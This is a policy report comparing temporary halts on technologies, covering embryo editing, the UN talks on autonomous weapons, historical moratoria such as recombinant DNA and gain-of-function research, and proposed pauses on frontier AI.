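Embryo research has repeatedly found reasons not to proceed. When Egli's team first tried CRISPR on human embryos in the laboratory, it mostly failed and deleted large sections of chromosomes, according to Columbia University. If clinics had offered CRISPR in 2018, patients might have discovered this damage through miscarriages or sick children. Researchers have since learned that messenger RNA can stop an embryo from growing and that one guide molecule can be far less accurate than another. These results suggest the learning chance, q, is high for harms that appear in the first week of development.

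Scientists can also learn basic biology from the same research. In June 2026, a team led from the University of Cambridge (2026) used base editing to show that human embryos need the gene NANOG to develop. Researchers had struggled to apply findings from mice to humans, according to Nature Asia's *Base editing reveals essential factor in human embryogenesis* (2026), so animal experiments could not simply have replaced this work.

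But better methods also make a moratorium easier to break. Egli expects his study to discourage clinics by documenting the risks. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks it will mainly encourage people who want designer babies. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* quotes another scientist, Alexis Komor, as saying "the cat's out of the bag". Both effects are plausible, and a moratorium that relies on research to settle whether editing is safe has to hold even as that research improves the methods.

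Harms that appear later in life are much harder to study this way. Scientists can study people born with the same DNA variant, which is one reason to prefer common variants, but the results can be wrong. A 2019 paper in *Nature Medicine* reported that people with two disabled copies of CCR5 had a 21% higher death rate. It was retracted within months because errors in the genetic data had produced the result. Studying natural variants also can't detect damage from the editing itself.

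Studies in monkeys could fill part of the gap. Rhesus monkeys take about four years to reach breeding age, so collecting data on the grandchildren of edited animals would take most of a decade, roughly the length of the proposed moratorium. Even then, ISCT warns, the results might not apply to people. The only direct human evidence would come from the three children born from embryos that He Jiankui edited. They are now about seven and eight, and no independent team has published a study of their health.

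## Autonomous weapons: treaty talks while the weapons enter service

Fertility clinics lose little by refusing to edit embryos, but an army that refuses a weapon may have to fight an enemy that uses it. If armies fear this enough, no ban on autonomous weapons could hold, however early it came. Governments began discussing a ban before most armies had any such weapons to give up, so the talks are a way to check whether rivalry between armies or dependence on the weapons has done more to block one.

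### The campaign and the experts' draft

In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. They wanted a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty behind the weak landmine rules of 1980, held their first meeting on the subject in 2014. The CCW is a framework to which governments add protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. They last added one in 2003, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. (Lex International, the Geneva group that publishes Løvold's reports, favours a treaty.)

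In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed negotiating binding rules. Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States replied that they could not support a new treaty in the CCW or anywhere else, the Future of Life Institute (2018) reported. Russia alone got the following year's talks cut from ten days to seven. At the five-yearly review conference in 2021, the parties agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Opponents of binding rules that year included the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel, according to Kahn's *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (2021).

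Two years later the parties told a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The last four words let supporters of a treaty and supporters of voluntary guidelines work on the same draft, but also put off the main disagreement.

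The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. They agreed on a description of the weapons and on the principle that lawful use requires human control and judgement. But they removed references to ethics, to whether a weapon is predictable and explainable, and to design and development. Human Rights Watch (2026) complained that Russia and the United States had insisted on these cuts. The removal of "development" matters most for timing, because rules that cover only use would still let companies build the weapons and armies organise themselves around them.

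### The two-tier proposal

Many supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the UN want to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons whose behavior their operators cannot predict, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The ICRC wants clear restrictions on the design and use of all other autonomous weapons. These could limit a weapon to certain targets, such as tanks, or to a small area and a short time. Under these rules, a navy could keep a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, but an army could not release a drone to hunt for soldiers.

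The experts' draft divides the weapons differently, applying its strictest rules to systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. That law already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon, so a ban on systems that cannot comply would forbid little that is now legal. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) objected that the draft did not deal with weapons aimed at people.

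Opponents of a treaty conclude that it is unnecessary. Russia argues that existing law already governs these weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department had "not been convinced that existing law is insufficient" and suggested that autonomous weapons might endanger civilians less than conventional ones, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. But in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), ICRC lawyer Georgia Hinds argues that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is a moral wrong that better technology cannot fix. She also points out that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law.

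The two sides could agree on every fact about accuracy and still disagree about a ban. Better software could answer the objection that autonomous weapons hit the wrong people, as it seemed to in Virginia for facial recognition. But the objection that no machine should decide to kill a person applies however accurate the weapon is.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states abstained. The total overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution did not require the instrument to be binding. The campaign counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules. During the November conference, it recorded 98 that supported or were open to negotiating them, according to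 Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The majority has also stopped growing. The ICRC noted that 164 states backed a 2023 resolution stressing the urgency of the problem. After three years of campaigning, the 2026 resolution contained a stronger request but won no more votes. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, opposed the 2026 one.

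Governments arrived at the review conference on 16 November with very different aims. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) and Løvold's later report on the committee chair describe the proposals for prompt negotiations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the European positions, drawing on Politico's reporting.

| Government | Position |
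|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol that year |
| Peru's ambassador, as a committee chair | 30 days over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028 |
| France | A "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol |
| Britain | Resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats |
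| United States | Five years to discuss voluntary guidelines |
| Russia | No negotiations |

The parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that any one of the 128 can block a proposal, even on small matters. On the first day Russia objected to the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other delegations had to continue informally to get round its veto.

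The supporters then weakened their own proposal in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces the changes through the last night. The supporters first replaced a binding "protocol" with an instrument that would have binding and non-binding provisions and that the parties would presume to be a protocol. They then dropped that presumption. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

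Experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. Brazil, Ireland and their partners accepted this because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. The Swiss government called the result a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

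Supporters could get around the veto to start negotiations. Article 8 of the CCW lets any party propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General must call a conference if a majority agrees, as Stop Killer Robots explains. A majority is 65 parties, and 70 had backed negotiations by September. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt the protocol the same way as the original convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so a single objector might still be able to block the final text.

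Willing states could instead write a separate treaty, as they did for landmines in 1997. No government could veto it, but those now refusing to negotiate could stay out, and several of them are developing the weapons.

### What armies are using

News reports about "AI weapons" often mix up three arrangements. In target suggestion, software proposes people or buildings to attack and a person decides. In assisted attack, a person picks the target on a screen and the drone flies the last stretch by itself, so it can still hit the target if jamming cuts the radio link. In autonomous attack, the machine searches an area, chooses a target and strikes it. Only autonomous attack clearly falls under the definition used in the talks.

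There is strong evidence that militaries use software to suggest targets. The Pentagon's Maven system, linked to the strike on the school in Minab, helps people choose targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army replied that the system was only a database for comparing intelligence. By the magazine's account, a person approved each attack, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Lavender, even though a 20-second check falls well short of the human control the treaty's supporters want.

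Evidence of autonomous attacks on people is much weaker. In 2021 a UN panel reported that fighters in Libya had used munitions that could seek out targets after losing contact with their operators. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* cited this as a sign that such technology was coming into use, but the panel did not establish that a weapon had killed anyone autonomously. According to the Ukrainian site Holovne v Ukraini, Ukrainian drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist in June 2026 that drones in a test about two years earlier had found and hit targets by themselves and may have killed people.

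The most detailed accusation concerns a small winged Russian drone that was heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), Tu.no's Norwegian summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the remains of this drone and others and say they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Ukraine has an interest in making this accusation, but physical wreckage is better evidence than a manufacturer's claims about its own weapon.

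Counts of weapons in service don't measure how often those weapons attack without human control. KSL reports that the Future of Life Institute has tracked roughly 200 autonomous weapon systems in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa, and that Russia has deployed about 3,000 Veter attack drones that can detect and engage targets autonomously. A drone with that ability may still have flown every mission under an operator's control. Casualties from other drones are even weaker evidence of autonomous attacks. Drones caused 80% of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan, according to UN figures cited by NPR, but people were still controlling such drones remotely.

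Jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to automate their drones. In September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported that AI already helped drones navigate and recognise targets without a signal, but could not yet fully replace the operator. A month later, Ukrainian troops described systems that find and strike a target with no operator, according to Radio Svoboda. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. As a partial substitute for automation, both sides also fly drones on long optical fibres, which jamming cannot affect, although the cable limits how far and how freely they can fly.

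In June 2026 the ICRC wrote in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that the weapons were "already a reality". In August, according to *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* (Burkhalter, 2026), neither the ICRC nor the UN could confirm that anyone had ever used weapons that target people without human intervention. The two statements are compatible if they concern different targets. Machines that choose which person to kill are new or still to come, but machines that attack objects have existed for decades. Warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980, and some drones have long been able to home in on enemy radar.

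Of the stages set out at the start of this report, automatic missile defence has therefore reached wide institutional use, while autonomous attack on people has reached first use at most.

### Why the ban on blinding lasers passed

In October 1995 the parties to the same convention, under the same consensus practice, banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and Switzerland had proposed action in 1986. The ICRC then held meetings of doctors, lawyers and weapons specialists and published their findings about an injury that surgeons could not repair. In 1995 a Chinese state company was offering a portable laser that could damage eyesight from far away, and Human Rights Watch publicised several American programmes. That September the United States dropped its opposition to a ban.

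The Americans probably decided that they had more to lose from other armies' cheap blinding weapons than to gain from their own. They also gave up little under the ban, because armies could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and accidental blinding did not break the rules. The ban passed by consensus because no major military power cared enough to object. So the consensus rule alone cannot explain the result in 2026, although it allowed Russia to block what most others wanted.

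The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer doubt that the ban on blinding lasers is a good model. In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), they argue that the campaign against autonomous weapons copied a strategy that had worked against blinding lasers and landmines, which were recognisable objects that caused distinctive and horrifying injuries. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, and the wounds it leads to are the same as those from any other missile or drone. It also promises armies a much larger advantage than lasers or landmines did. Rosert and Sauer warn against relying on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, since machines may improve. They would prefer campaigners to ask for a duty to keep humans in control and to defend it on grounds of human dignity.

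Their point about injuries also applies to enforcement. If an army used blinding lasers, its victims' injuries would be evidence of the violation, but a death from a drone strike doesn't show who or what selected the target. That is why the Ukrainian investigators had to study wreckage.

Campaigners have taken up part of this advice. "Meaningful human control" is now their central demand, and the ICRC argues from human dignity. They have had less success getting either idea into the draft, and the experts cut its reference to ethics. Even with better arguments, a campaign can fail if a government with a veto wants the weapon.

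### Would an earlier date have helped?

In an invented example, two hostile armies each score 0 if neither has autonomous weapons and −2 if both do, because both pay for them and neither gains an edge. If only one has them, it scores 3 and the other scores −5. Without a treaty, each army does better with the weapons whatever the other does, so both build them.

A treaty helps only if an army does better by obeying it than by cheating. Suppose the rival discovers a secret programme with probability p and responds by building its own weapons. The expected value of cheating is then 3(1 − p) − 2p, or 3 − 5p. Obeying is worth 0, so an army will obey only if p is above 0.6.

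If both armies already rely on the weapons and each loses 1 by giving them up, obeying is worth −1 and p has to exceed 0.8. If each loses 2, obeying would not be the better choice even if cheating were certain to be discovered. An early treaty would therefore succeed where a late one failed if p were 0.7. If p were 0.4, both would fail, so the date would make no difference.

For autonomous weapons, p is probably low. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but the difference between an assisted attack and an autonomous one may be a software update. An army could install it in an afternoon and remove it before an inspection. Examining wreckage raises p a little, but only after someone has used the weapon.

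The record of the talks also suggests that rivalry was a bigger obstacle than dependence. The United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea rejected a treaty in 2018, before the full-scale war in Ukraine made drones central to the fighting, and all four were still resisting binding rules in 2026. If dependence were the main obstacle, they should have been more willing to negotiate in 2018, when they had less to give up. They may already have been spending money on research by then, but a ban before that spending began would have had to come before anyone was campaigning for one.

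Two facts fit this explanation poorly. Pakistan has favoured a ban since 2013 despite having fought several wars with India, perhaps because the weaker side in a rivalry expects to lose an arms race. The United States also changed its vote between 2023 and 2026, while its main rivals stayed the same. The change of president in 2025 explains that more simply than rivalry or dependence does, and another election falls in 2028, the year the experts finish their work.

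Dependence on autonomous weapons may still make a treaty harder to reach from now on. According to Stanciuc, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Its officers have a budget and careers to protect, and a future president who wanted a treaty would have to overrule them.

### Has the window closed?

The argument that it is too late to ban autonomous weapons rests on how far the technology has spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that criminal groups and even individuals can buy or build some autonomous weapons. Governments cannot reverse that by agreeing to stop, but the bans on gas and landmines show that a ban can keep a weapon out of regular armies without eliminating it. What armies buy affects the conduct of a war far more than what hobbyists build.

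Supporters of a treaty say there is still time. In August, the ICRC appealed to governments to act while they had "a chance to set limits". The best evidence for this is that autonomous attacks on people remain rare or unproven. Activists themselves told ABC News that armed forces had used such drones only in select instances and had not rolled them out widely. But one reason most armies have not bought the weapons is that the software has only just become good enough. The governments asking for delay could use the next two years to buy them.

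A third possibility is that the window never existed, because there was no separate object to ban. Cameras, chips and image-recognition software have peaceful uses, and the same drone can be legal or illegal depending on its settings. This is the most serious difficulty for a ban on production, but it is less serious for a ban on use, because governments have already written one that depends on how a weapon is triggered. Under the 1997 landmine treaty, an army may use a directional charge if a soldier sets it off but not if the victim does. Governments could similarly allow a weapon if a person chooses the human target but not if a machine does, though violations would be harder to prove.

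What governments do by the end of 2028 should make some of these claims more plausible than others.

| Claim | Behaviour that would support it | Behaviour that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The window has closed | States that now want a treaty buy the weapons, then ask for exemptions or drop their support | Armies that have used autonomous attack give it up |
| The window is still open | A major producer accepts a binding ban on targeting people, and armies keep human approval even under jamming | Armies make autonomous attack on people routine during the talks |
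| The window never existed | Governments sign rules that every system in service already satisfies, and cannot agree which weapons the rules cover | Governments agree on a test of human control and withdraw or modify weapons that fail it |

A treaty without Russia and the United States would be harder to interpret. If Britain, South Korea or Turkey joined, it would be good evidence that states with capable arms industries can still accept limits. It would be weak evidence if only states without autonomous weapons joined, just as a city's ban on software it never wanted is weak evidence about the timing of bans.

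Another deadlock in 2028 would also leave the cause unclear. Russia could block a binding protocol because its army has come to depend on the weapons, because it fears falling behind, or because it doubts anyone could enforce the rules, and the vote would look the same in each case. Purchases, military orders and wreckage would be better evidence of its reason.

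## Do temporary halts buy time or lapse?

A moratorium is meant to hold a technology back while people decide what to do about it. Without one, armies can keep buying autonomous weapons while experts spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument on them. Proposed lengths range from six months in a 2023 open letter on AI to ten years in the latest appeal on edited embryos, but how a moratorium ends may matter more than how long it lasts. In the earlier worked example, with the learning chance q at 0.3, a moratorium was worth 1.8 if the government lifted it only on evidence of safety, but it would be worth just 0.4 if it lapsed when research found nothing.

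A halt can end on a fixed date, when somebody meets a condition, or when a body votes to resume. The choice determines whether supporters of the halt must act to extend it or opponents must act to end it.

### Fixed dates

California's halt on facial recognition in police body cameras began as a proposal for a permanent ban, which state assembly member Phil Ting introduced in 2019. The state senate first amended the bill to expire in 2027, then moved the date up to 2023, the Tenth Amendment Center reported, and passed it by 22 votes to 15. A bill needs 21 votes in that chamber, so it may well have passed only because of the end date. A Hawaii Tribune-Herald editorial, *Police body cams should not be tools of surveillance* (2022), blamed the time limit on pressure from police.

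The law closed one loophole by also barring officers from asking another agency to run a search for them. But it required no study, report or review before its automatic repeal on 1 January 2023 (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2019).

In May 2022 a bill to make the ban permanent fell two votes short in the senate. Nineteen senators voted for it, nine voted against it and twelve did not vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1038* (2022). If the original law had not included an end date, the nine opponents would have needed the votes of all twelve non-voters to repeal it.

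A bill to restore the ban passed the assembly in 2023 but stalled in the senate. Ting had by then switched to proposing rules under which police could use the software, and those bills failed too. In an ACLU blog post, *Once again, California refused to endorse face surveillance*, Cramer-Mowder (2024) celebrated the defeat of the third such bill in five years. California was left with neither a ban nor rules. Ting complained that state law had "absolutely no parameters" for police use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1814* (2024).

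A fixed expiry date helps opponents who can wait, because the halt lapses if legislators deadlock. Suppose that each time a halt comes up for decision, its supporters have a 40% chance of winning a majority, its opponents have a 30% chance, and there is a 30% chance of deadlock. A halt that ends unless legislators renew it has a 6.4% chance (0.4³) of surviving three decisions, while one that continues unless they repeal it has a 34.3% chance (0.7³).

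Companies can also wait out a temporary halt more easily than campaigners can. Axon, the main American supplier of body cameras, gave up facial recognition in 2019 on the advice of its ethics board but kept researching it in the laboratory. In December 2025 it began testing the software on the cameras of about 50 officers in Edmonton, Canada, with a watch list of about 7,000 people, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Axon's chief executive said the company could apply the lessons to evaluations in the United States. Axon was following its own policy as well as California's law, but it had plenty of other products to sell while it waited. Campaigners have to keep a coalition together until the renewal vote, which may come long after the public has lost interest.

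The American halt on nuclear test explosions also had an end date, but it continued past it. In 1992 Congress barred tests for nine months and then allowed up to 15 more before October 1996. President Clinton never ordered one. Only the president could order a test, and the whole world would have noticed, whereas any police force in California could start using the software without telling anyone once the state's law expired. A halt is more likely to survive its end date if resuming requires one person to make a conspicuous decision.

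### Conditions

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, including Paul Berg and David Baltimore, asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. One would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would have put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* proposed that the halt last "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and scientists had resolved some of the open questions. This was a modest condition because it required an attempt at evaluation rather than proof of safety. The signatories also included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique and had strong reason to want the halt to end.

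The same letter called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). The participants replaced the halt with a scale of precautions. Experiments that looked more dangerous required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out this scheme, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned it into detailed guidelines in 1976.

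The later American halt on gain-of-function research had a similar condition. In this research, scientists alter viruses or other agents in ways that can make them more harmful or contagious, partly to learn what might happen in nature. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The decision cut off 21 studies, according to *Discover*, though officials later exempted about half. Funding was to resume after officials had weighed the risks and benefits and written a framework for reviewing proposals. They published the framework on 19 December 2017, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the halt the same day.

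The framework required a panel to review the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them. Some experts complained that the framework left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The panel also reviewed very few proposals, two according to a later NIH statement.

In May 2025 President Trump again suspended funding for risky gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a stricter policy, but they took more than 14 months. NIH said it would resume funding in countries not considered a threat once the new oversight was in effect, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids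 federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function work and requires an independent review before research that might become dangerous can proceed. Even then, the policy kept the suspension in place until agencies had set up the reviewers and issued their own guidance, for which they had another 180 days.

A condition therefore gives power to whoever decides it has been met. In 1974 the scientists who set the condition also wanted to get back to work. In 2025 the officials who had to build the new review lost nothing if it came late, while virologists with suspended grants could do little but complain. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Some scientists who favour tighter rules found the wording too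 vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

### Votes to resume

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops after October 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. Approval by the member governments required 62 of their 87 weighted votes, and the other ten countries had only 57. The European Commission could have approved crops itself when the governments deadlocked, but it did not.

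A minority could thus keep the halt going without winning a vote for it. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel later called it a de facto moratorium because nobody had formally adopted it, according to InforMEA. The EU told the panel that no moratorium existed, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. It is hard to ask officials when a halt will end if they deny that there is one.

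The EU's de facto moratorium on approving genetically modified products ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for import as food, a month after new labelling and tracing rules took effect. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the WTO in 2003, and the panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. The complaint probably added pressure, but it cannot fully explain why the moratorium ended, because the Commission had proposed the new rules in 2001. By the time of the ruling, the EU had decided on 10 applications and was reviewing more than 30 others, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium*. American industry groups put their lost exports at about $300 million a year.

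### Do halts lapse with nothing learned?

California's halt comes closest to this fear, but people did learn something during it. A researcher at Purdue University found in 2020 that matching faces from body cameras could fail every time when the wearer was moving. Legislative staff found no evidence that the ban had significantly hampered the police, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since officers who had never used the tool were unlikely to notice its absence. Most of what legislators knew in 2022 favoured renewal, but the ban lapsed because its supporters were two votes short.

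The recombinant DNA halt gave scientists time to agree on cautious rules, but with only seven months before Asilomar, they learned little about the hazards. Better evidence came later, from research done under those rules, and it showed which ones they could drop. Experiments in 1979, for example, found that bacteria carrying a mouse virus's DNA were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH had begun relaxing its guidelines by then.

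Evidence mattered even less in Europe. A review of 81 research projects, published by the Commission in 2001, found no greater risk from genetically modified plants than from conventionally bred ones. The halt continued for three more years because the five governments had asked for labels rather than proof of safety.

### Do halts become permanent by inertia?

Supporters of a technology worry that a temporary halt will become permanent, and nuclear testing seems to bear this out. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Voluntary halts have lasted for decades without the treaty in force.

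Inertia doesn't fully explain this. France stopped testing in 1992, resumed in 1995 under a new president, carried out six tests amid worldwide protests and then stopped for good. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea from 2006 to 2017, so countries that badly wanted to test went ahead. The United States had already carried out more than 1,000 tests and spent heavily on a substitute, using computer simulations and experiments without nuclear explosions to check ageing warheads. Its halt had lasted 33 years when Trump called for new tests in October 2025, and his energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The halt held best where a good substitute had reduced demand, as the third view predicts.

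Europe's experience with genetically modified crops gives the fear more support. Imports resumed in 2004, but European farmers have since grown only one modified crop on any significant scale, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved before the halt. Yet many governments chose this result. When a 2015 law let countries ban farmers from growing modified crops, more than half did.

The 2025 gain-of-function suspension outlasted its original timetable by more than ten months. Officials deliberately turned it into a ban on federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. Inertia better explains the delay to the other research, which the government says it is willing to fund after review.

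### What the halts that produced rules had in common

| Halt | What would end it | What people learned meanwhile | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | An attempt to evaluate the hazards | Little about the hazards, more about containment | Graded safety rules, later relaxed |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | A framework for reviewing proposals | Which experiments carried the most risk | Reviews of a few proposals, then a new suspension in 2025 |
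| European crops, 1998–2004 | Enough votes, which depended on labelling rules | No unusual risk found | Labelling and tracing laws, imports but little planting |
| California body cameras, 2020–22 | A fixed date | High error rates, no known harm to policing | No ban and no rules |
| Nuclear tests, since the early 1990s | At first a date in the United States, later a treaty | How to maintain warheads without explosions | A treaty not in force, and a halt that most nuclear powers kept |

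The halts on recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and European crops all led to rules that officials then applied. In each case, the people who wanted to resume needed rules first, and a particular body was responsible for writing them. Cohen and Boyer could not in good conscience resume the postponed experiments until the precautions were settled. Seed companies had a reason to accept labels they disliked. California's police did not need rules, because they would be free to use the software on 1 January 2023 with or without them. California's halt was also narrow, so narrow scope does not explain the difference.

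Five cases are only weak evidence for this. If three of the five halts had such a condition and three produced usable rules, the chance that they would be the same three by luck is one in ten. That would be modest evidence if someone had predicted the pattern beforehand, but anyone who searches five well-known cases for a common feature will probably find one. If the nuclear halts count as a fourth success, because they led to a treaty text and a monitoring network, the chance that all three halts with the condition would succeed by luck rises to two in five.

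Another possible explanation is that halts produce rules when an agency is in charge and lapse when a legislature is, whatever the end condition. NIH could impose rules on scientists by attaching them to grants, and the European Commission had a large staff to draft laws, but supporters in California had to win a majority of legislators against organised opposition from the police. A legislature could test this explanation by ordering an agency to write rules and keeping the halt in force until the agency had done so. It could also set a date by which its members had to vote on whether to continue the halt, to guard against the kind of delay that followed the 2025 suspension.

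## Frontier AI: when would a pause have to start?

Campaigners, researchers and politicians have proposed several halts to frontier AI since 2023, but none has become law. The proposals differ in what they would stop and what would trigger the halt, so a date early enough for one may be too late for another.

### What the proposals would stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called on laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. No major laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his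 own AI company that July.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a shorter statement, about superintelligence alone. It called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers can do so safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But a prohibition that ends once stated conditions are met is a moratorium. A company could comply with this one and still train stronger models, as long as it stopped short of superintelligence.

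A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, would impose limits much earlier. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations (the arithmetic steps that chips perform) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would prohibit new models trained with less computation than some already in use. People could keep using the existing ones. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, and the halt could last for decades.

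A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines a ban with a pause. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently forbid AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons. Reason's critic was referring to these traits when he complained that the bill would outlaw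 AI already in use.

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. A prosecutor could hardly test for that ability safely, so the draft also bans earlier steps, including automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI without a person approving each stage. Individuals could face life imprisonment. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026, but the government will not support it. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

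| Proposal | What it would stop | When it would start | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At once | The passing of at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | At once | Scientific agreement on safety, and public support |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | When the United States, China and others agree | Years of success in making AI safe, among other conditions |
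| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | Superintelligence permanently, advanced AI temporarily | When it becomes law | New federal rules, which would end only the pause |
| ControlAI's draft bill | Superintelligence and automated AI research | When it becomes law | Repeal |

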